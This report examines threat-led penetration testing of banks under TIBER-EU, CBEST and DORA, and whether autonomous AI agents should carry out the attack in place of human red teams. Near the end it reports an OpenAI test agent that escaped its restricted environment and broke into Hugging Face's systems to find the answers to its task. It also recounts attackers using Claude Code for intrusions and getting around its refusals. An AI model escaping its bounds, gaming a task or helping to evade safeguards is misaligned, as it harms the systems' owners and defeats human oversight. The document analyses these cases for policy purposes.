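# AI attack agents in place of human testers in the red-teaming of critical institutions

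## How threat-led penetration tests work

A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) is an authorised attack on an institution's live computer systems, modelled on the real attackers it faces and overseen by a public authority. Banks, clearing houses, stock exchanges and large insurers undergo such tests in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Specialist testers, the red team, spend months trying to reach the systems that payments or trading depend on. The institution's own defenders, the blue team, do not know a test is under way. The aim is to find out whether the defenders would detect or stop a capable intruder.

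UK regulators have used a scheme named CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The European Central Bank (ECB) published its own framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), in May 2018 and updated it in January 2025, the month the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply. DORA requires selected financial firms to undergo these tests. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, written for the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, describes DORA and its technical standards as binding rules on what a test must achieve, and TIBER-EU as non-binding guidance on how to carry it out.

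Regulators designed these schemes around human attackers, but AI systems can now carry out long stretches of a network intrusion on their own. Some people would let AI agents conduct the attack in place of the red team. Others would keep human testers in charge and give them AI as a tool, or keep AI attackers off live systems altogether.

### What a threat-led test adds to other tests

A bank can test its security more cheaply than with a threat-led penetration test. Springlex's *Article 25 Testing of ICT tools and systems*, an online copy of part of DORA, lists a dozen options, from questionnaires and source code reviews to scans and ordinary penetration tests. Under *Chapter IV* of the act, firms must run ordinary tests at least once a year. The FMA, Austria's financial regulator, treats the list as a set of examples in its guidance, titled *DORA*, so firms need not run every test on it.

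In a vulnerability scan, software checks each machine against a catalogue of known weaknesses and lists the matches, but nobody tries to exploit them. In an ordinary penetration test, testers attack a particular application or part of the network, often with the knowledge of the staff who run it, and report the weaknesses they could exploit. The ECB, in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), acknowledges that penetration tests give a detailed picture of technical faults, but objects that they often look at one system in isolation and leave out the full course of a targeted attack on an entire institution, including its people and procedures. Mroczka (2026), in the Polish journal *Internal Security Review*, quotes a definition of threat-led testing that stresses starting from the threats a particular organisation faces.

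If a bank had a neglected server, a scan would flag it as out of date, and a penetration test would show that an outsider could break into it. A threat-led test would show whether someone could get from that server to the payment system, and whether anyone in the bank's security centre would notice.

In a supervisory stress test, the supervisor describes a bad event and the banks work out how they would cope, but nobody attacks their systems. In the ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test, 109 banks answered questions about an imaginary attack that had already damaged the databases of their core systems, and 28 of them also had to carry out a real recovery exercise. Such a test measures recovery after the defences have failed, whereas a threat-led test measures the defences themselves.

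### Who takes part, and who must

Five parties take part in a TIBER-EU test. The control team is a few people inside the institution who know about the test, manage its risks and can halt it at any time. The blue team is everyone else who defends the institution, including staff at its outside IT suppliers. A threat intelligence provider, always an outside company, researches who might attack and how. The red team testers carry out the attack, and the law sets conditions on their experience and independence. A test manager from the authority follows the whole test, approves its main documents and can refuse to recognise it if the institution breaks the rules. All of them refer to the institution by a code name.

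Firms whose failure would spread through the financial system must undergo tests. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the technical standards for DORA tests, covers banks that regulators have designated as systemically important, securities depositories, clearing houses, the leading trading venues and the largest insurers. It also covers payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the two preceding years. An authority may exempt any of these firms if its risk profile does not justify a test, and may add others.

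### A TIBER-EU test from notification to attestation

**Preparation and scoping.** The authority opens the test with a written notification and a meeting. The institution names a control team lead, who prepares the initiation documents: a project plan with target dates, contact details, secure channels and the code name. Once the test manager validates these, the lead assembles the control team. Its members need to be at the top of the escalation chain for security alarms, so they can stop a false emergency before somebody calls the police.

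The control team then decides what the test will cover. It starts from the institution's critical or important functions, meaning those whose disruption would materially harm its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. The ECB suggests a maximum of about ten functions. For each function the team lists the supporting systems, and for each system it sets at least one flag, a target whose capture shows that the testers reached their objective. These choices go into the scope specification document, which the institution's board approves and the authority validates. The testers may enter through any part of the institution's IT estate, even if only a few systems are targets.

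The control team hires the threat intelligence provider and the testers, and assesses the risks. Testing can crash live systems or destroy data, so the team has to make sure that backups work before testing starts. The contracts prohibit, among other things, unauthorised destruction of equipment, deliberate interruption of critical functions, attacks on systems outside the scope, and bribing or threatening employees.

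The threat intelligence provider gathers information about the institution as an attacker would see it from outside, such as leaked passwords, web addresses that imitate its own, and careless posts by staff. It also gathers information about the attackers, their motives and their habits. The provider uses both to draft a broad set of scenarios, and the control team lead selects at least three. Together, the selected scenarios must cover attacks on the availability of a service, the integrity of data and confidentiality.

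One of the three scenarios may depart from known threats. The ECB calls it scenario-X, and it can be based on techniques that experts expect but nobody has yet seen in use. Under the present rules, human testers could play an intruder with AI tools beyond those of any known criminal group in this scenario. The provider writes everything up in the targeted threat intelligence report, which the test manager approves.

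The testers turn the scenarios into a red team test plan. For each scenario, the plan lists the attacker they will imitate, that attacker's goals, the flags, the expected route and the help the testers may need. It also states which techniques they may and may not use, including how far they may go in deceiving employees. A schedule divides each scenario into getting in, moving through the network, and acting on the target and getting out. The control team and the authority must both approve the plan and any later change to it.

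During the live attack, the testers may depart from their plan. When a route is blocked, the ECB expects them to invent another, as a skilled attacker would. They log every action and report to the control team and the test manager at least weekly. The ECB also recommends daily contact, especially in critical phases. If the testers find a dangerous weakness, the control team may have it repaired during the test, as quietly as possible.

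If the defenders detect the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test, and the test manager has to agree. In exceptional circumstances, such as a threat to data or services, the control team lead can suspend the test. As a last resort, the test can continue as a limited joint exercise between attackers and defenders. In one form of this, which the European Commission calls "catch-and-release", the defenders detect the testers and let them go, and the attack resumes.

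**Reporting.** Once all sides agree that the attack is over, the control team lead tells the blue team about the test. The testers write the red team test report, which covers the routes that worked and those that failed, the flags they reached and missed, the help they received, and the root cause of each success. The blue team then writes its own report, which compares the attack steps with what it detected and includes log entries as evidence. The testers also remove the software they planted and report the accounts they compromised, preferably after the two teams have gone over the attack together.

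The red and blue teams first replay the attack step by step along a common timeline. They discuss what the testers could have achieved with more time and which countermeasures would have stopped them. In purple teaming, named for the mixture of the two colours, they then try out or talk through alternative attacks and cover matters that the live phase could not.

**Remediation and attestation.** The institution writes a test summary report and a remediation plan. For every shortcoming, the plan gives the cause, the fix, the staff responsible and the risk of not fixing it. All parties also give each other feedback on how the test was run. Once the authority has approved the two documents, it issues an attestation, which other authorities can rely on instead of ordering their own test. The attestation records facts such as the dates, the functions in scope and the length of the attack in days.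 It certifies that the institution ran the test properly but does not grade how well the defences held. The ECB says that nobody passes or fails a TIBER-EU test, and calls the tests snapshots, not comprehensive assessments.

### The timetable

Article 26 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires selected firms to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years. The supervisor may ask a firm to test more or less often, depending on its risk profile and circumstances. For each test, the delegated regulation sets most of the time limits, and the ECB adds indicative durations where the law has none.

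| Step | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation documents | Within 3 months of notification | Binding |
| Scope specification document | Within 6 months of notification | Binding |
| Threat intelligence | 4 to 6 weeks | Indicative |
| Red team test plan | 2 to 3 weeks | Indicative |
| Live attack | At least 12 weeks | Binding |
| Red team test report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack | Binding |
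| Blue team test report and replay | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack | Binding |
| Test summary report and remediation plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that it has assessed both teams' reports | Binding |

A bank that used its full allowance at each step would need 62 to 65 weeks from notification to remediation plan, not counting the time the authority takes over its approvals. The attack takes twelve of those weeks, the legal minimum. Much of the rest is spent on the bank's own decisions, the research and the follow-up, so a faster attacker would shorten the whole process much less than one might expect. The European Commission based the minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, and therefore on the pace of human testers. It wanted to give them enough time to execute every phase of an attack and reach the flags.

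### Flags and leg-ups: an invented example

Suppose a medium-sized bank puts its outgoing payments in scope. The control team sets three flags on the payment system, which let the testers prove that an attacker could steal data, steal money or stop payments for a day, without causing that harm. To capture the confidentiality flag, the testers must read a marked file in the queue of waiting payments. For the integrity flag, they must prepare a one-euro transfer between two accounts the bank has opened for the test, and stop before releasing it. For the availability flag, they must show that they have the rights to shut the system down, without using them.

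Testers may still be outside a bank's systems five weeks into an attack, with staff having reported every deceptive message and no breach of the systems that face the internet. A real criminal group might keep trying for another six months, but the testers have only seven weeks left, and the law and their contract forbid some methods that criminals use. If the test stopped here, the bank would learn nothing about what happens once an attacker gets in.

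A test stalled like this calls for a leg-up, which is agreed help that lets the testers go on to the next stage. The test plan provided for one at this point. With the test manager's approval, the control team gives the testers a standard laptop and an ordinary employee's account. It may not hand over a flag or switch off a security control, since the ECB advises against both. From the laptop, the testers reach the payment system in nine days and capture the confidentiality and integrity flags. In the third week, the blue team notices them trying for the availability flag and shuts them out.

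"Two flags out of three" is a poor summary of this test. The bank kept the attackers out for five weeks, was weak on the inside for at least nine days, and protected the most disruptive target. Readers also need to know what help the testers received and when, so both the red team's report and the final summary include the log of these leg-ups. Testers can also get help at the start, as information about the systems in scope, and in the ECB's experience institutions that share more of it gain more from the test.

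### CBEST and similar schemes

A CBEST assessment has much the same structure, with an initiation phase, threat intelligence, a penetration test based on that intelligence, and a closure phase that includes a remediation plan. Some terms differ. The people inside the firm who know about the test form the Control Group, and the scope consists of "important business services".

The larger differences are in the regulator's role. A CBEST starts when the regulator asks for one as part of its supervision or after an incident, or when a firm volunteers and the regulator agrees. The Bank of England sets no fixed three-year cycle. The Bank calls CBEST a "regulator-led assessment" and puts supervisors and cyber specialists on the same team, which uses the results to form a view of the firm's security. By contrast, the EU rules strongly encourage authorities to keep test managers from supervising the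 same institution during the test, so that it stays a learning exercise.

CBEST is also stricter about suppliers. Both the threat intelligence company and the testing company must hold CBEST accreditation, whereas the ECB recommends accreditation "where feasible". The suppliers also grade the maturity of the firm's threat intelligence function and assess its ability to detect and respond to attacks. The regulator then combines the findings from many firms in a periodic thematic report.

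Related schemes exist beyond these two. The G7's *G-7 Fundamental Elements for Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (2018) offers non-binding common principles to authorities that want to set up a scheme. The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Implementation Guide* (2024) describes STAR-FS, UK regulators' adaptation of CBEST for firms that are not systemically important. CREST, which accredits CBEST suppliers, describes another framework for financial firms, called TLPT-FS. Hong Kong's banking regulator has iCAST, and Australia's financial regulators have CORIE. Outside finance, the UK communications regulator Ofcom runs TBEST for telecoms companies, and the British government has GBEST for its own departments. TIBER-EU is open to any sector, and the ECB mentions telecommunications and utilities as candidates.

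### What an AI attack agent is

An AI attack agent is an AI model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it plan, use tools and act on a network without step-by-step human commands. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and code that responds to text with text. It cannot act on a network by itself. The harness gives the model an objective, such as a flag, along with whatever the agent has found so far. The model replies with a next step, such as a request to run a particular program. The harness runs the program and returns the output to the model, which chooses another step, and the cycle can repeat thousands of times. A vulnerability scanner also works without supervision, but it runs a fixed set of checks, while an agent chooses each step based on what it has just found.

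The harness also determines which tools the agent has, which machines it can reach, what it remembers, how long it runs, and when it must wait for a person's approval. Two agents built on the same model can therefore attack very differently, and putting a new model in the same harness also changes how the agent attacks. Developers add safeguards, the refusals and filters that stop a model from helping with an attack, so a red team would need a model whose safeguards allow authorised work. Some models are open-weight, so anyone can download their files and remove the safeguards. Even with the same model and harness, an agent may take a different route on each run and reach a flag on one attempt that it misses on the next.

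## The case for letting AI agents carry out the attack

Under the European Commission's rules, a threat-led penetration test copies the methods of real attackers. If real attackers now hand much of their work to AI, a red team that works without it copies methods that are going out of date. A bank could hold off such a team for twelve weeks and still be unprepared for criminals who use AI.

XBOW's *The European Central Bank Just Made Autonomous Offensive Security a Board-Level Problem* makes the case most directly. XBOW sells penetration testing by autonomous AI agents, and the article ends by offering a demonstration. It responds to a July 2026 letter in which the ECB told large banks to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The author complains that the ECB told banks to patch and monitor faster but not how to check that the faster defences work. "The testing methodology has to match the threat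 model," the author writes, and if attackers use many agents, "your testing and defenses have to use them too". But XBOW also reports that the ECB recommended exercises with high-speed attacks, so the ECB's advice on testing was less lacking than the author suggests.

Ethiack, which also sells AI penetration testing, links the same argument to DORA in *AI can hack a bank in 21 minutes*. It argues that a bank can only know whether it would survive an AI-driven attack if it agrees to "be subjected to an AI-driven attack today, by someone on your side", and describes DORA's threat-led tests as a step in that direction.

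The argument works only if attackers are using AI for the intrusion itself, not just to write malicious code or deceptive emails beforehand.

### What attackers use AI for

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarises what each account did and matches the resulting 13,873 actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Between them, the accounts had used Claude in all 14 of the catalogue's categories, from early reconnaissance to the final damage.

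Most of this use was preparation. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack tools, and 84% used it to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, which is a large part of a red team's work in a live attack.

Guru and colleagues also scored each account from 0 to 100, based on the user's intent and skill, how much the model could help, and actual or possible harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The 54 accounts that moved through networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Use shifted somewhat toward work inside networks, as attempts to list a victim's user accounts rose by 8.9% between the same two periods and tool development fell by 12%.

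The study covers only the accounts banned by Anthropic that had enough detail to classify. It leaves out criminals who ran open-weight models on their own machines or escaped notice. The researchers concede that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk, and they relied on Claude to grade the users' technical skill. The data cover what people did with Claude but don't show how many intrusions succeeded. Within these limits, the study supports the modest claim that criminals use AI widely and a growing minority use it on live networks. AI gave most of the accounts the kind of help that a human red team could also get from it without handing over the attack.

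### Two attacks in which AI did much of the hands-on work

An espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted and reported in November 2025 gives proponents better support. The attackers compromised government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary penetration-testing tools, and Claude carried out commands instead of suggesting them. It mapped the victims' systems, broke in, collected passwords and keys, moved further into the networks and sorted the data it found. When it encountered unexpected systems, it changed its approach without waiting for an operator.

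People still set the strategy and directed the final removal of the data. Guru and colleagues infer that the operators kept the decisions with serious consequences and delegated the rest. The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although its 30 techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in its harness, which let the model join one stage of the attack to the next.

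The second attack, on nine Mexican government agencies, ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, summarises the investigation by the security company Gambit Security. According to the paper, a single attacker took more than 150 gigabytes of data relating to as many as 195 million people. Live Science, which also relied on Gambit, attributed the attack to a small group of people.

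The attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. These tools let one person analyse data from hundreds of servers, which would normally take a team, and adapt attacks to unfamiliar systems in hours instead of days or weeks. Gambit estimated that Claude Code executed 75% of the remote hacking activity. The cheapest subscription that includes Claude Code costs about $20 a month.

Humans had a larger part here than in the espionage campaign. The attacker broke into several of the agencies manually and directed the whole operation. Claude refused some requests and asked for proof of authorisation, which the attacker had to get around. Crisanto and colleagues add that standard measures, such as installing available security updates, could have closed many of the weaknesses.

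Even so, the attacker breached nine organisations in less time than the twelve weeks that EU law gives a red team to test a single bank. The comparison favours the attacker, because a large bank should be harder to enter than a government agency with neglected systems, and a criminal need not worry about causing an outage.

For this reason FS-ISAC, the financial industry's threat-sharing body, was cautious about generalising. In its *Sector Risk Advisory*, which drew on UK tests from April 2026, it saw no clear evidence yet that AI could consistently carry out large-scale attacks on well-defended organisations, and it expected the near-term danger to fall mainly on those with weak security. Several newer models have been released since, but the evidence from real attacks is weak on the same point, because neither of these two campaigns shows what AI can do against a major bank whose defenders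 are watching.

### Faster and cheaper attacks

According to CrowdStrike figures cited by Crisanto and colleagues, criminals took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to spread from the first machine they entered to others on the network, 65% faster than the year before. The security company's figures cover criminal intrusions in general, so the increase in speed cannot all be attributed to AI.

Attackers also exploit new flaws sooner than they used to. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cyber-security team, reports in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery* that Google put the average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and at minus seven days in its 2026 report, meaning that attackers typically strike before a repair exists. Ethiack gives a much higher figure for 2018, around 770 days, but it measures the time until attackers exploit a flaw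 on a large scale. The "21 minutes" in Ethiack's headline deserves less weight because it comes from one guest at a round table, who described attacks that AI agents had built and executed in that time, and the article names no bank hacked that quickly.

The main public estimate of cost is from Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, a BIS bulletin. They reckon that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and that users pay for. An attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, and about a fifth as much on other leading models of mid-2026. Cheaper models, such as Grok or DeepSeek, could cut this to $50 to $100.

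These are computing prices per attempt, not records of what criminals have paid, and they leave out the attacker's time and the work of building a harness. Aldasoro and colleagues give no success rate for the cheap models, and on the simulated company network they discuss, even the two strongest models took full control in only some of their attempts. But at the bottom of the price range, attacks would still be cheap even if most of them failed. If a $100 attack worked once in twenty attempts, a success would cost $2,000.

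Aldasoro and colleagues also explain why AI suits attack in particular. Most steps in an intrusion produce an immediate result, such as an error message, that a model can use to decide what to try next. An attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every system all the time. They conclude that attackers may gain more than defenders even if both adopt AI at the same pace.

The UK authorities accept much of this premise. On 15 May 2026 the FCA (Financial Conduct Authority), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI, the most advanced models available. They wrote that the models' cyber capabilities were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at greater speed and scale and lower cost, and they expected the risks to grow as stronger models arrive. But they compared the models with one skilled practitioner, which is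 a lower bar than a team of specialists with months to work together. They advised firms to consider AI-enabled defences that could match the speed of such attacks, and did not mention using AI attackers as testers.

### What agents would add to a test

A bank that does the minimum under DORA undergoes twelve weeks of live attack every three years, which is less than 8% of the time. A small team doesn't have time to try every route, so some remain untested. Between tests, the bank changes its software and attackers acquire better models. The law firm Linklaters suggests that each new generation of models may leave the previous round of defensive testing incomplete. At Ethiack's round table in Lisbon, security chiefs from banks and insurers complained that compliance rules built around tests "every year (or three)" did not make them more secure.

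Speed is the strongest reason to use an AI agent as the attacker. Defenders who catch a human team on its third day inside have not shown that they could stop an intruder who needs half an hour. Human testers can follow a fast attacker's plan, but they are limited to human reading and typing speeds.

Agents could also test more widely. CERT-EU's team argues that an agent that tries thousands of approaches an hour will find more weaknesses than an expert working by hand, even if most of its attempts fail. XBOW stresses that agents can combine findings. A scanner may report two minor faults separately, while an agent can use one to reach the other and show that together they expose customer records.

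An agent could also try the same route again the week after the bank repaired a weakness, and then every month. Human testers normally leave after the purple teaming, and the next full test may be years away. Each repetition would cost little by the BIS estimate, though someone would still have to supervise the agent and deal with what it found.

Ethiack advertises that its product works about 30 times faster than a manual penetration test, but this is the seller's own figure for ordinary penetration tests. The time saved on a formal threat-led test would be smaller, since the attack takes up only about a fifth of the timetable.

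XBOW's agents test applications, and Ethiack's search an organisation's exposed systems for exploitable weaknesses. A threat-led test of a bank also covers its staff and its blue team. The companies therefore make a better case for frequent AI penetration tests between threat-led ones than for replacing the red team. Neither argues for removing people altogether. XBOW wants AI to fight AI "while keeping humans in control", and Ethiack pairs its agent with human hackers.

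### Support from people with nothing to sell

The most useful evidence here comes from CERT-EU, which has no testing product to sell to banks. Its staff built a system of AI agents from publicly available models, with a separate agent for each kind of weakness, and ran it through the stages of a professional penetration test. The system consistently found real, exploitable flaws in production-grade applications. CERT-EU now advises organisations to use AI to search their own systems "before adversaries do", but says a person should stay involved in decisions on exploiting a weakness, which a fully autonomous attacker would make alone. It also warns that defenders have to check every finding and repair, work that criminals don't have to do.

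Some banks are moving in a similar direction. SouthState Correspondent, the arm of a US bank that serves other banks, recommends replacing annual audits with continuous testing and using AI that a person supervises without approving each step. According to ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley all have access to Claude Mythos. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that UK firms told the FCA AI models were improving their discovery and analysis of weaknesses, though the results depended heavily on the harness. The FCA introduced no new rules or expectations in response.

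Financial authorities have not gone as far as the sellers. Crisanto and colleagues list how authorities in eleven jurisdictions responded to Mythos, and none of those authorities proposes AI agents as testers. They prefer to put AI into the test scenarios. The Bank of England plans to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA (2026), is developing a framework for testing how banks respond to and recover from a breach, with a first run planned for late 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues come closest to the proponents when they suggest that regulators design extreme scenarios with AI-enabled attack paths, but a human red team could carry out those attacks too.

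*CyberAId* (2026), a design for AI-based security at financial firms, also proposes continuous attacks by AI agents. The agents would attack payment systems and trading interfaces inside a digital twin, a replica of the bank's infrastructure. This would allow the repeated testing that XBOW wants without the risk to live systems, but the bank's defenders would not face a surprise attack on the systems they guard.

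### How a tester's agent differs from a criminal's

The main objection to the argument is that a tester's agent may imitate a criminal poorly, even if both use AI, because they may not have the same model. In June 2026 a US export control directive led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models from users outside the United States for almost three weeks, as Crisanto and colleagues recount. A European red team that was relying on either model for a test would have lost its attacker partway through. The directive would not have affected criminals using an open-weight model, although the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that such models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

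Safeguards can leave testers with a stronger or a weaker agent than criminals have. Criminals must work around refusals, as the attacker in Mexico did, and Anthropic (2026) reports that persistent attackers continuously try to get past its protections. Anthropic and OpenAI both give verified security professionals more freedom, so a tester in one of their schemes might have a more willing agent than most criminals have. A tester outside these schemes, who could not legitimately trick the model into cooperating, might have a weaker one.

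The harness is even harder to copy. It mattered more than the number of techniques in the espionage campaign, but Guru and colleagues point out that MITRE ATT&CK has no entries for an AI that runs an attack from stage to stage or decides for itself where to go next. Threat intelligence providers use catalogues like this to describe attackers to the red team, so they can list what the espionage group's agent did but have no standard way to describe how it worked.

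Criminals and testers also have different aims. A criminal can accept a crashed server, while a tester's agent has to stay within scope, avoid damage and stop once it reaches the flag. One security chief at the Lisbon round table compared the defenders' position to facing a machine gun while firing back one carefully aimed shot at a time. An agent that must pause for checks and approvals loses some of its speed, which is the best reason for using it.

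Proponents can answer that human red teams also copy real attackers imperfectly. They accept leg-ups, obey contracts and never steal the money, and regulators still find their tests worthwhile. An agent need not match a particular criminal gang to show whether the blue team can keep up with a machine, and TIBER-EU's scenario-X already allows testers to depart from known threats. This is a fair reply, but it supports using agents because they are useful opponents. Proponents who rely on it can no longer argue that agents are required because a test must copy real attackers.

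Taken literally, that argument favours a person who directs AI agents, because people directed both the espionage campaign and the Mexican breach. The case for an autonomous attacker also depends on a forecast that the human share of the work will keep shrinking before a bank's next test, which may be up to three years away. Guru and colleagues expect better harnesses to make attacks far more autonomous. An accident in July 2026 gave the forecast some support. During an internal OpenAI test, an agent escaped its restricted environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to its task. Nobody had told it to attack the company. However, OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards and supplied a great deal of computing power, and Crisanto and colleagues caution that the incident does not directly reflect the risk from publicly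 available tools.

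## The case for human testers who use AI as a tool

Some people accept that attackers use AI but still want a person to run the test. They think a named and qualified human should plan the attack, direct it and be accountable for it, while AI speeds up parts of the work.

CTDefense, which sells penetration tests in Europe, supports human testers using AI as a tool. In its tests, AI agents map the client's systems, confirm known weaknesses and repeat the checks when something changes. Senior testers agree on the scope with the client and write and sign the report. They also look for flaws that only someone who understands the business would notice, such as a payment system that accepts a refund of a negative amount. The company says mapping that took a junior analyst three days now takes ninety minutes. It expects that within a year competitors will undercut any firm that refuses to use agents,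 "and rightly so".

CTDefense sells human-led tests, so it has as much commercial interest in this answer as XBOW has in the opposite one. Its argument that only people can join many steps into one intrusion is also out of date, since Claude did much of that in the 2025 espionage campaign. The better reasons for keeping a human in charge would hold even if agents were excellent attackers.

### Why a person should run the attack

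If a test stopped a bank's payments for an afternoon, customers and supervisors would want to know who had decided to take the risk. Under TIBER-EU, the bank is responsible for the test and its risks. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) includes a model contract checklist, under which one person at the testing company should be accountable throughout the contract. CTDefense writes that "an agent cannot be deposed", meaning that no court can question it under oath.

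Accountability is a reason to have a human direct the attack, but only a weak reason to have one merely sign off on it. If an agent took ten thousand steps overnight and a tester signed a summary in the morning, the tester would take the blame for decisions they hadn't made. Accountability makes a test safer only if the person responsible knows roughly what the agent will do next and can stop it.

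Directing an attack also takes judgement about harm. Testers work on systems that customers are using, and the European Commission expects them to respect ethical and legal limits. A human tester who gained control of a payments server on payday might wait until the evening before touching it, without being told to. An agent might not, unless its training or instructions covered the case. Crisanto and colleagues similarly conclude from the break-in at Hugging Face that an agent with no malicious aim can still pursue a narrow task in a harmful way. Human testers crash systems too, and software can follow a written ban without getting tired, so the case for human judgement is strongest for harms that the written rules don't anticipate.

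The European Commission requires a red team to have skills in social engineering, which means deceiving staff into helping an attacker, and in physical penetration, which means getting into the premises. Software cannot enter the premises, but it can write convincing deceptive emails and help testers write them in the bank's own language, as the ECB expects. However, the employees who are targeted have not agreed to take part, and if a phone call becomes distressing in a way that no plan foresaw, a human caller can notice and hang up.

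CTDefense illustrates the importance of people with the 2025 attack on Marks & Spencer, which cost the British retailer about £300 million. The attackers combined fairly ordinary technical access with weaknesses in human procedures. The EU rules require the red team to have the skills for break-ins and phone calls, but don't require either in every test. The need for these skills is a reason to include people on the team, but not to give them every task.

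The last reason is trust, because a bank that undergoes a threat-led test lets outsiders look for ways into its most important systems. The ECB advises banks to choose those outsiders by their reputation, history and ethics, and wants testing companies to run background checks on their staff. *Your Autonomous Pentest Agent Might Be the Biggest Vulnerability in Your Network* (2026), a post by a red-team instructor, compares a full-access agent to a contractor with no confidentiality agreement, background check or insurance. The comparison is a little unfair, because the company that supplies the agent can sign the agreement and buy the insurance.

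The instructor's other worry, about where the data goes, is harder to dismiss. Unless the model runs on machines that the testers control, the agent sends whatever it finds inside the bank to the model's host. DORA requires that the handling of test data create no risks for the institution, according to the copy of the law in Cyberday's *Article 27*. The ECB's checklist also calls for a data transfer agreement if anyone outside the European Economic Area processes or can access the data. A testing company could avoid much of the problem by running an open-weight model on its own hardware, but such models trail the best closed ones by several months.

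### What the rules require of testers

Neither the European Commission's delegated regulation nor the ECB's procurement guidance mentions AI. Their requirements are written for red teams made up of people with careers, employers and reputations.

Article 27 of DORA, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 27*, allows institutions to use only testers "of the highest suitability and reputability". Testers must show expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red team testing. They must be certified by an accreditation body in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They must also provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of the test.

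The delegated regulation turns these general demands into specific requirements that a bank can check. External testers must supply CVs, certificates and at least five references from earlier assignments, and carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. The team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two more testers with two years each. Between them, its members must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. Before signing a contract, the bank sends the authority evidence that the testers qualify, and it may not hire them if the authority finds that they do not. In exceptional circumstances, a bank can hire testers who miss some of these requirements, provided it takes and records measures against the added risk.

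EU rules restrict how banks can use their own staff as testers. The authority must approve them, and each must have worked for the bank, or for an IT company in its group, for the past twelve months. At least every third test must use external testers, and a team that mixes the two counts as internal. Banks under the ECB's direct supervision may not use internal testers at all. One of the ECB's concerns is that employees already know what the bank's defenders can detect.

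In the UK, the Bank of England requires an independent testing company with CBEST accreditation. The company's staff who deal day to day with the firm being tested include a CREST Certified Simulated Attack Manager. That qualification belongs to an individual, so the checks under CBEST cover a person as well as the company.

The table applies these requirements to a provider whose people sign the documents while an agent carries out the attack. The middle column restates the rules. The right-hand column is interpretation, and no authority appears to have ruled on any of these points.

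| Subject | The rule | Interpretation if humans sign and an agent acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation (DORA) | Only testers of the highest suitability and reputability | The company may have such a reputation. A model released a few weeks ago has had no time to earn one. |
| Certification (DORA) | Accreditation by a body in an EU country, or a formal code of conduct | The company and its staff can comply, but their certificates would not cover the agent. |
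| Experience (delegated regulation) | A manager with five years' experience and two testers with two years each | The provider complies if three such people are on the team. The agent cannot be one of them. |
| References (delegated regulation) | At least five earlier assignments | The provider complies on paper, even if humans did all five without an agent. |
| Insurance (DORA and delegated regulation) | Full cover, including for misconduct and negligence | The answer depends on whether the policy covers harm done by autonomous software. |
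| Prohibited acts (delegated regulation) | No uncontrolled changes to systems, and no unauthorised testing outside the scope | The ban still binds the provider. A change that nobody expected the agent to make would probably count as uncontrolled. |
| Clean-up (delegated regulation) | Removal of planted software and secure deletion of captured passwords | The provider can comply if it has a complete log of what the agent did. |
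| Internal testers (delegated regulation) | Twelve months' employment | An agent cannot be an employee. The rules do not settle whether an agent built by the bank would turn an external team into a mixed one. |
| Accreditation (CBEST) | An independent, accredited company, with a certified attack manager as a main contact | The provider can comply if the company and the manager keep their roles. |

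### Could the humans sign while an agent acts?

The legality of using an AI agent depends on whether the law would treat it as a tester or as a tester's tool. An agent that counted as a tester would fail the requirements because it has no CV, employer or years of experience, none of which a tool needs. The delegated regulation defines the red team as "the testers, internal or external, contracted for, or assigned to" a test. It sets no minimum share of the attack that these testers must carry out by hand.

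The regulation also seems to be written on the assumption that some testing software will run unattended, since it lists "scope and date kill switches" among the testers' duties. Read literally, it would probably allow three experienced people to use an agent as their tool, but it was not written with agents in mind.

The European Commission considers highly skilled testers essential for reducing the risks of a test on live systems. The ECB calls its own requirements deliberately stringent, because inexperienced testers could harm the institution. Skill prevents harm only if the skilled people make the decisions, so a provider whose staff only sign off on an AI agent's work would find it much harder to satisfy the purpose of the rules.

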